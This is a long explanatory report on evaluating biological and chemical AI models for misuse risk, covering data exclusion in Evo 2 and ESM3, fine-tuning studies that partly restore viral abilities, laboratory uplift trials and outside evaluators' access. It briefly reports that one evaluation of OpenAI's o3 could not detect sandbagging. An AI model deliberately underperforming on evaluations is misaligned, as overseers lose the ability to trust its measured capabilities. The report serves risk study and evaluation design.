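EvolutionaryScale released a small version of its ESM3 model with open weights and offered the larger versions only through its servers. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the open version's training data left out virus-related material and some proteins from organisms on the US list. The company also removed potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

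The announcement of Biohub's *ESM3* promised rigorous evaluation of risks before public deployment but gave no scores. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the team's statement that experts had tested the open version and judged that the benefits of release outweighed the risks. The supplement to the model's paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025), reports tests of how well the open version predicts the effects of mutations in viral and non-viral proteins. The tests showed that excluding data from training had substantially reduced its performance on viral proteins. Evo 2's developers got a similar result from the same kind of test.

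Some developers assess risk mainly by reasoning about the training data. The paper on *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, rates the model's biosecurity risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't measure what the model can do, because a model can generalize to viruses that weren't in its training data. Two later studies of Evo 2 examined this possibility.

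### Does Evo 2's data exclusion hold?

Eight months after Evo 2's release, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) published the first study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, which introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval. The team came from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities, and had no part in building Evo 2. They tested the model as released and after further training, measuring how well it predicts viral sequences, virulence and the effects of mutations.

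Further training partly restored the ability to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, an older protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses.

But the restored ability was weak. Further training had brought Evo 2 level with an unfiltered model that was itself poor at the task. If the data are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.164 means that the model would correctly pick the fitter of two mutants about 55% of the time. A correlation of 0.034 means it would do so 51% of the time, and chance would give 50%. For comparison, a version of Evo 2 of the same size reaches a correlation of about 0.51 on BRCA1.

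Wei and colleagues also found that a probe could predict the effects of mutations from the released model's representations, without further training of the model. The correlation was 0.159. They concluded that the model already contained knowledge relevant to viruses despite the exclusion.

Their control makes this less striking. They ran the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model that had not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher, which implies that Llama scored about 0.10, nearly two-thirds of Evo 2's score. Llama presumably scored that high because the probe itself had learned from its labelled examples. Evo 2's advantage over Llama is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than Evo 2's score alone.

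The virulence test gave similar results. The best probe of Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.46 with measured virulence, 77% above Llama's best. That is the highest score here, but it is based on a few hundred measurements of one type of virus, influenza A, so it may not hold for others.

This test also showed that measuring only perplexity can mislead developers. Further training made Evo 2 much better at predicting the viral sequences but hardly changed the probe's ability to predict virulence, which is more worrying. A model with high perplexity might also have representations that already contain useful information.

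In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post about the research, Wei, Siegel and Henderson called Evo 2's predictive abilities "too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponized today". They still regard data exclusion as a useful first step, but object to relying on it alone. In general-purpose models, its effects have sometimes survived attempts to undo them.

### Predicting immune escape

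In the second study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training would help Evo 2 with a virus absent from its training data. They compared the released model with two further-trained versions, one trained on viruses that infect humans and the other on bacteriophages. The bacteriophage version was a control, to show whether any improvement came from the excluded viruses or merely from extra training.

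On human viruses that neither version had trained on, median perplexity was 3.83 for the released model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the version trained on human viruses. Random guessing would give a perplexity of 4, so all three did only slightly better than chance. The difference between the control and the version trained on human viruses was not statistically significant. The latter had become much better at predicting the viruses in its new training data, with a median perplexity of 2.16, but the evidence that it had also improved on unseen viruses was weak.

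The test of immune escape gave a clearer result. The researchers tested how well each version could identify mutations in the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, that would help it evade antibodies. None of the versions had been trained on that virus. The released model and the control did no better than chance, but the version retrained on human viruses reached an AUROC of 0.59, which means it would rank a mutation that helps the virus escape above one that does not 59% of the time. EVEscape, the tool built for this purpose, scored 0.8.

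Someone who wanted to predict immune escape would therefore gain little by retraining Evo 2, because a specialized tool predicts it better. Black and colleagues respond that a single retrained model might be useful for many other tasks that they did not test. Limited computing power also meant they had to use a cut-down version of Evo 2, so their results may underestimate what retraining could achieve. Both studies used a model with 7 billion parameters, although Evo 2 also has a 40-billion-parameter version.

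The low score may also reflect a limit of the method, since sequence models seem to predict immune escape poorly even when trained on viruses. *A systematic evaluation of the language-of-viral-escape model using multiple machine learning frameworks* retested an earlier approach on several viruses. The models' scores gave some indication of whether a mutated virus would still function, but were less useful for identifying mutations that escape immunity. If later models overcome this limit, the weakness of data exclusion would matter more, because retraining on the excluded data restores little capability in Evo 2 but could restore much more in those models.

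Black and colleagues were less independent of the developers than Wei's team. Two of the six, Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, had worked on Evo 2's original safety assessment. That connection does not seem to have softened the group's conclusions, since it reported a weakness in a safeguard the two had helped to assess. The study is harder to check because the group withheld its code and some details of its methods, which could have helped someone repeat the work for harmful purposes.

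Neither study could affect the decision to release Evo 2. The open weights let independent researchers test the model without permission, but by then anyone else could download it too. By March 2026 the model had more than 100,000 downloads on one hosting site, according to *Evo 2*, an update from Arc Institute, which led the project. To inform a release decision, evaluators would have to do this kind of further training before the weights are public.

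### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

One convincing success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Red-teaming looks for such successes by having testers deliberately try to produce harmful behaviour. For genome models, one example is GeneBreaker, which tests whether users can get released models to produce sequences from the kinds of viruses that developers excluded from the training data.

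Ruling a danger out is much harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not try the right thing. Black and colleagues argue that biological models need tests designed to show, with enough confidence, that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Such a test needs high sensitivity, meaning that it would almost always detect the danger if it existed. Evo 2's developers showed that the released model failed at several tasks involving human viruses, but the later studies showed that this did not rule out the same abilities in a modified version.

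An evaluation can also miss a model's ability if it tests too few designs. Arc Institute's researchers used Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages similar to ΦX174. They made and tested 285 designs, of which 16 reproduced and inhibited the growth of the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. If an evaluator had tested only ten of these designs, chosen at random, there is a 56% chance that all ten would have failed, and the evaluator might have concluded that the model could not design a working phage. Even with 50 designs, the chance of finding no working phage would have been about 4%.

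A success rate of about 6% can be enough for someone who can make many attempts, even though it would be disappointing in a finished product. Black and colleagues point out that failure matters less in misuse than in beneficial work, because releasing an ineffective biological agent does less damage than relying on an ineffective vaccine. They therefore doubt that perplexity is a good measure of danger. A model that predicts natural viruses badly but occasionally produces a working and very unfamiliar design could be more worrying than one that predicts them well but only produces designs similar to them.

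They would also like tests that evaluators can reuse on many models, so that each new model does not need its own. This may conflict with the aim of ruling out dangers, because models differ in their inputs and outputs.

### Safe laboratory proxies

The phage experiment also matters because the two independent studies measured almost nothing but prediction. Black and colleagues acknowledged that they should ideally have tested sequence generation as well. Only laboratory work can show whether a generated design works, so they suggest experiments in secure facilities with safe biological proxies, like the harmless organisms that Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind.

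The phage project shows what a proxy could reveal, although it was not a safety test. Phages infect only bacteria, but a phage genome still has to work as a whole to produce a virus that can reproduce. The experiment showed that an Evo model can help design a small viral genome that does so, but not that it could do the same for a human virus. Evo 2's training data included phages but excluded viruses that infect humans, and the researchers gave the model further training on thousands of related phage genomes. The phage they imitated has only 11 genes, and larger, more complex genomes may be much harder to design.

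Arc Institute says that a phage designed with Evo 2 would be very unlikely to harm human cells, because the proteins that the released model generated for disease-causing human viruses were "effectively random". It also says that future, more capable models will need further safety work.

ESM3's developers ran another harmless experiment that could serve as a proxy. They used the model to design green fluorescent proteins, which biologists use to make parts of cells visible. One of the first 96 designs they made was very unlike any natural protein but was 50 times dimmer than natural versions. They then used ESM3 to continue from that protein and made another 96 designs. Several were about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, and the best differed from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 positions.

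An evaluator who stopped after the first round would have underestimated what ESM3 could achieve with laboratory feedback. A proxy test should therefore allow several rounds of design and testing if a real user could do the same. But a fluorescent protein is easy to judge, since it either glows or does not. Traits such as transmissibility depend on many parts of a virus and on the host, so success with a fluorescent protein is weak evidence that a model could design them.

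### Chemical models

The best-known warning about chemical models is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), which described a model that normally proposed new medicines while avoiding toxic ones. When the researchers had it look for toxicity instead, it generated in under six hours 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. They included known nerve agents, none of which had been in its training data.

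The experiment showed that a model built to avoid harmful molecules can also find them. It also gave an early sign that leaving specific dangerous examples out of the training data may not be enough to prevent this. However, the model produced only a list of candidates. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction. They also did not show that anyone could manufacture them, and the nerve agents the model rediscovered were already in the scientific literature.

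Testing is much less developed for specialised chemical models than for biological ones. Most published safety tests in chemistry, such as sets of questions that check whether a model gives out hazardous information about chemicals, are for general-purpose models. Those tests cannot be used on a model that takes in and produces molecular structures rather than text.

The methods used for biological models could be adapted to chemical ones. For example, an evaluator could check whether a model ranks ordinary solvents by toxicity in the same order as existing measurements do, without asking it to design anything harmful. Deciding how to respond to a high score would be harder than running the test. Drug developers need accurate toxicity predictions to discard unsafe candidates early, so excluding toxicity data would make the model worse at one of its main safety functions. Limiting who can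 use these models may be more practical than trying to remove the ability.

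## Do test scores show what people can do in a laboratory?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a model like that would help a beginner at a laboratory bench, so researchers have since run experiments on people.

### Defining and measuring uplift

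Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they already had, usually the internet. It can be measured as a difference or a ratio. If 2% of people complete a task with the internet alone and 6% with a model as well, the difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If the figures are 60% and 64%, the difference is still 4 points but the ratio is 1.07.

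The difference is the number of extra people who succeed, four in every hundred in both examples. The ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. It can look dramatic when hardly anyone succeeds without the model, and it can't rise far when most people already do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement. The effect may be zero, or negative if the model gives bad advice.

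If people chose whether to use a model, the more motivated or skilled ones might choose it more often, and their success would make the model look useful. Random assignment prevents this by letting chance decide who gets the model. Apart from access to the model, the two groups, called arms, then differ only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a gap in results chance alone is likely to produce.

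Researchers also name one result in advance, the primary endpoint, as the main test. If they measured twenty unrelated outcomes that the model did not affect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The method for calculating it produces a range that contains the true effect in 95% of trials. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that the model makes no difference.

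### A trial with 153 beginners

From June to August 2025, the research organization Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

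The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to an arm with language models and the internet, and 76 to an arm with only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The model arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The researchers blocked AI tools in the internet arm. All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before they learned which arm they were in.

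There were five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

Together the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which study arm each sample came from.

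The primary endpoint was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model arm did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet arm (6.6%). This is a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with the models reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

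In the secondary results, the model arm had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant among all participants. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time. The model arm also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

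Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider (79.7% versus 62.5%) and significant. This comparison is less reliable because people may have dropped out for reasons related to their arm, in which case excluding them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. The share of people who completed each step was higher in the model arm for 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. The models seem to have helped people start and make more progress, even if they did not help them finish.

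The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the primary endpoint would have been with more completions. But it makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold improvement, unlikely for these models and these users.

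### How much a null result rules out

The power of a trial is the chance that it will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Suppose that a model truly doubles completion from 5% to 10%, and that a trial has 75 people in each arm. The average gap between the arms would be 5 percentage points, but luck would make it larger in some trials and smaller in others. The standard deviation of the gap is:

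√(0.05 × 0.95/75 + 0.10 × 0.90/75) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points

To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed gap must reach about 1.96 standard deviations, or 8.4 points. That is 3.4 points more than the true gap, so the trial would detect a real doubling only if random variation added at least 3.4 points, which happens about 21% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take about 435 people in each arm.

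Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the three tasks, which would have given the trial 90% power. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot show that the models gave no uplift.

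The trial is more informative about the difference than about the ratio. A rough calculation from the same counts puts the upper limit of the difference at about 7 percentage points, well below the 15 points the forecasters expected.

Estimates of risk depend on the size of the effect. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

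### The pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier and much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), reported more encouraging results for the model. It recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Their task, which takes about three days, was to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five of them, chosen at random, had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

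| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With such small groups, these numbers are almost no evidence of uplift. If o1 had no effect, its group would still have at least three of the four first-attempt successes 26% of the time by chance, and at least three of the five confirmed products half the time. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which probably raised success in both groups.

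The researchers' observations were more useful. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, people often got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on describing how people use a model, and where it helps or misleads them, rather than on statistical significance. They recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without the model, because there is little room for uplift if most people succeed anyway. But a task can also be so hard that almost nobody finishes it in either arm, as happened in the Hong trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend letting participants try each stage of a procedure even after failing the one before, which would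 let researchers see uplift at a single stage when hardly anyone completes the whole procedure.

### Is laboratory skill the barrier?

Some researchers think that high scores on written tests make models look more dangerous than they are. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a biological attack as a chain of stages, starting with an intention and an idea, followed by making and testing an agent, and ending with its release. Information is needed mostly in the early stages, so a model that supplies better information may hardly change the chance that someone completes the later ones.

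Peppin and colleagues also reviewed the studies that compared language models with the internet. RAND, a research institute, tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular concern about AI and biological risk, and called for research on the whole chain.

Their description of the chain is persuasive, but the null results are weaker support. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, and these assessed people's plans and answers rather than laboratory work. They also used models from 2023 and early 2024.

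The Hong trial seems to fit this position better, since models that outscored experts on written tests gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the trial with a study of tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Tacit knowledge may explain the contrast. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that, at least for now, AI can contribute less to work that depends on such knowledge. Participants in both arms of the Hong trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

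But poor laboratory skill was only one reason people failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, 2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial's DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model arm as having asked for the right materials. Since only 12 of them succeeded, laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle.

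However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the laboratory stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). The models had often given bad advice on a problem that required no laboratory skill.

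The 41% may overstate what the others could have done with good advice, because people who found the right pieces despite the models' mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Their team came from RAND and SecureBio, and SecureBio designs the kind of benchmark whose value is in dispute. But the finding rests on records of what participants used, which are stronger evidence than a general argument about skill.

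Others at SecureBio object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues (2026) say that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, but they argue that someone may be able to do harm without that skill. The Hong trial supports the claim about basic techniques, since more than half of the internet arm learned to keep cells growing without a teacher. It gives less support to the claim about harm, because so few people completed all three core tasks.

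### Skilled users and newer models

Trials with beginners may understate what a model can do for someone who knows how to use it. An experienced biologist can ask a precise question and recognize a wrong answer, while a beginner may follow bad advice for days. In the Hong trial, 40% of participants with access to a model never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. The heaviest users were no more likely than others to succeed at growing cells.

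Experts may also have less to gain, because they can already do much of what a model would teach. The Hong trial and the Los Alamos pilot can't settle this because both recruited only beginners. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped to run the Hong trial, wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts. He expects these to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and dual-use research needs closer oversight.

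The models have also improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. But their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and beginners would still have to do the laboratory work.

Other features of the Hong trial could make models look more useful than they would be to an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, and models without safety filters, and they did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. It is unclear whether these features outweigh the participants' inexperience. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate models' real-world effect.

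### Results that arrive after the models have changed

Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Hong trial ran for eight weeks after long preparation, and its team of four worked on the project for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with a few days left. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models they described were at least six months old.

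Righetti thinks cost is less of an obstacle to such trials than the shortage of people who can organize them. He puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench.

He suggests that developers keep using benchmarks for each release, and that researchers run a trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using large trials to find where a model helps people, then turning those points into tests that evaluators can run quickly on every new model.

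Under Righetti's plan, a developer might release a model before anyone knows how much it helps people in a laboratory. The developer must be able to tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a large uplift, so Righetti limits the plan to reversible releases, which rules out open weights. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones can take months to develop.

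### Turning trial data into a decision

Even with a well-run trial, a developer has to decide how much uplift is too much. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, propose deciding this before the trial begins. They want researchers to specify who counts as a non-expert, which kinds of attack the study covers, and what result would count as "material uplift".

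Their study had three groups. One used only the internet to plan an attack on paper. Another had a pre-release model from the start. The third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates *generative uplift*, when a model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from *revisionist uplift*, when it helps them improve an existing plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped produce.

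Under the main rule, the improvement must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each would have to meet a 0.5% level. The improvement must also be at least 10% of the scale, or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Material uplift requires at least one measure to meet these two conditions for both generative and revisionist uplift. Further criteria cover the quality of the model's instructions and whether the plans are likely enough to work.

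Gupta and colleagues collected usable plans from 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Only the radiological results met the threshold for material uplift. The developers then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a second round of testing. Experts rated 19% of the model-assisted work in biology and 69% in chemistry as expert-level or better, but neither field showed material uplift over a search engine.

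Such a rule prevents a developer from looking at the results first and then deciding that they are acceptable. But nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would work, and a laboratory trial might give a different answer. Also, because a model fails only if it shows both kinds of uplift, it could be very helpful for writing plans from scratch and still pass if it did not help people revise them.

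The 10% requirement can also exclude a large relative increase. Biological plans made with the model's help had, on average, an estimated chance of about 7% of leading to the release of an agent. If the figure without the model had been 3%, the model would have more than doubled it, but the rise of 4 points would be too small to count. Another measure, such as the accuracy of the plan, might still have triggered the rule.

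A model also passes under the rule if a study finds no significant uplift, although a small study may miss uplift that exists. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the threshold. The mid-2025 models would still pass on the primary endpoint of the Hong trial, because the upper limit was about 7 percentage points and the threshold is 10. But an increase of 7 points from the internet arm's 6.6% would mean that about twice as many beginners completed the work.

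## What makes an outside evaluation independent and checkable?

An uplift threshold is only useful if people outside the company can trust the test result that the developer compares with it. They have good reason to trust that result if the evaluator was free to test and report as it saw fit, and if the published report gives other experts enough detail to check the work. Both conditions depend heavily on the developer, which controls the model, most of the information about it and sometimes the evaluator's fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each developer.

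### The AEF-1 standard

Eight organizations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, open methods and the protection of sensitive material. *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how SecureBio, which helped write the standard, meets each condition.

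SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the launch version, and another without filters or refusal training. It can't force a developer to supply either, so its policy is to state in its public report which versions it had, and to say if the access was too limited to assess something important.

To limit conflicts of interest, SecureBio discloses whether a company paid for an assessment. Some companies cover its costs, and in other cases it accepts no money. It never takes funding that depends on the results, and it gives developers no control over its work. Brundage and colleagues describe a subtler pressure that these rules address less well. Because developers take part voluntarily, an evaluator may soften its criticism for fear of losing access to the next model, and disclosing payments would not reveal this.

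SecureBio also chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes, but it has no authority to remove an unfavourable result. SecureBio tells readers whether the removed material affects its conclusions, which matters because a company could describe an embarrassing detail as a trade secret.

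Open methods are harder to achieve, because publishing a test can ruin it. SecureBio reports which tests it ran, with what software and settings, but keeps some questions secret. It regularly compares models' scores on the secret questions with their scores on the shared ones. If a model got 70% on the shared questions and 50% on equally hard secret ones, it had probably seen some of the shared ones in training. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to do better on particular tasks. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the secret questions are clear or the marking is fair.

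SecureBio withholds hazardous details. To decide what counts as hazardous, it uses the BioTIER prompts that a model should refuse, consults academics, civil society groups and governments, or does both.

### What developers and governments emphasize

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described the developers' view that outside assessment should complement a company's internal testing, never replace it, and that the developer should choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The Forum said evaluators should get "only the minimum information necessary". AEF-1 instead calls for evaluators to have sufficient access to assess what they are testing. The two standards could be equivalent if everyone agreed on what was necessary, but a developer usually has to decide that before anyone knows what the tests will find.

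The Frontier Model Forum lists rigorous methods, relevant expertise, appropriate access and secure handling of information among the features of an effective assessment. The list has no rules on who pays or who controls publication. It also allows a company's own staff to carry out some open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues would not accept such staff as independent.

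The Frontier Model Forum describes what different kinds of review can catch. An outsider who repeats a developer's test may find a software error or learn that small changes in wording affect the score. Someone who reviews only the documents would miss these problems but might notice that the test measures general microbiology knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. The statement "external experts reviewed our results" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also describes what the experts did.

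Governments have concentrated on how to run tests. In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published its first guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It applies to existing tests that software can mark. It does not cover tests of safeguards, tasks for agents or studies of human uplift. Apart from the written questions, most of SecureBio's work with GPT-5.5 is also outside its scope. The guidance has no section on conflicts of interest or publication rights.

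But NAAIMES explains well how evaluators can mislead themselves. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 ways of wording the instructions and reports the best score. Some of that score will be luck, because the best wording will partly be the one that happens to suit those particular questions. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to adjust their methods on 70–80% of the questions and reserve the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

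This makes the score less precise. A test with 322 questions, like SecureBio's virology test, would have between 64 and 97 left for the final score. With 80 questions, a score of 52% has a standard error of about 5.6 points, compared with 2.8 points for the full set. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of questions in each part is what matters.

### Three levels of access

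An outside evaluator's access can range from a week of asking the model questions to a full inspection of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make evaluations easier to compare on this point.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Errors that remain likely |
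|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question the model, read its answers and written reasoning, and test versions without refusals or filters | Main topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, and how well the filters perform | Missing rare behaviour, hidden triggers, and abilities that appear only with the right prompt |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further and see the probability it gives to each word | Also the methods of internal tests and the settings for running the model | Missing faults that are visible only in the model's internal calculations |
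| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change those internal calculations | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the filters' thresholds | Missing dangers that nobody thought to test, or testing a version that later changes |

Rare behaviours can be easier to measure with grey-box access than with black-box access. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access, who can only ask questions, has a 61% chance of never seeing it in 500 attempts. An evaluator with grey-box access, who can see the probability of each word, can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works only for an answer the evaluator already has in mind, and it is more complicated for models that reason at length first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning.

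Further training is most useful for testing open-weight models, as the later studies of Evo 2 showed.

White-box access should give the most accurate results, but the evidence for this comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model.

Some evaluations have fallen short of even the lowest level, AL1. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. The institute concluded that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. AL1 includes the model's written reasoning, though this might not have revealed sandbagging either.

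Evaluators also usually have too little time. Charnock and colleagues call for at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, a figure they took from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and more at AL3. But outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays. It had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, but still only 16 weekdays between its first access and the public release, and seven after OpenAI supplied the updated variants.

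In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but can seldom design a new one, repeat a test that failed or investigate a surprising result. Brundage and colleagues add that technical problems take up some of the time, such as strict limits on questions per minute, or a developer updating the model halfway through and making earlier results obsolete. Even with more time, if the developer keeps changing the model, the version tested in the first week may differ from the one released in the fifth.

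### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that giving evaluators access to a model could lead to theft of their intellectual property. Researchers have shown that the word probabilities available with grey-box access can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator that works for several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Leaks could be dangerous as well as expensive. A malicious user could exploit a leaked method for getting past a model's filters, and a leaked version without refusals could help whoever obtained it do harm. Giving evaluators access also takes staff time, often just before a launch, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work.

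Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can work through the developer's servers so that the weights stay there. The developer can set evaluators' accounts to expire automatically and can log every file they open. Evaluators can read the most sensitive documents in a room at the company's offices. Standard contracts would save negotiating time, and a single contact person at the company could handle requests.

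Evaluators need protection from developers too, because a company that can see the questions could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee they won't. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where a test can run on a model without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

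Charnock and colleagues conclude that leading companies could offer AL2 today. They suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already agree to outside assessments voluntarily. This argument is weak because companies have mostly agreed to limited access, which shows only that they find limited access worthwhile. The argument from other industries is stronger, because banks and drug companies regularly show outsiders equally valuable information.

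### When staff talk to an evaluator

Evaluators learn much of what they know from talking with the developer's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised the question of what those staff may say. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

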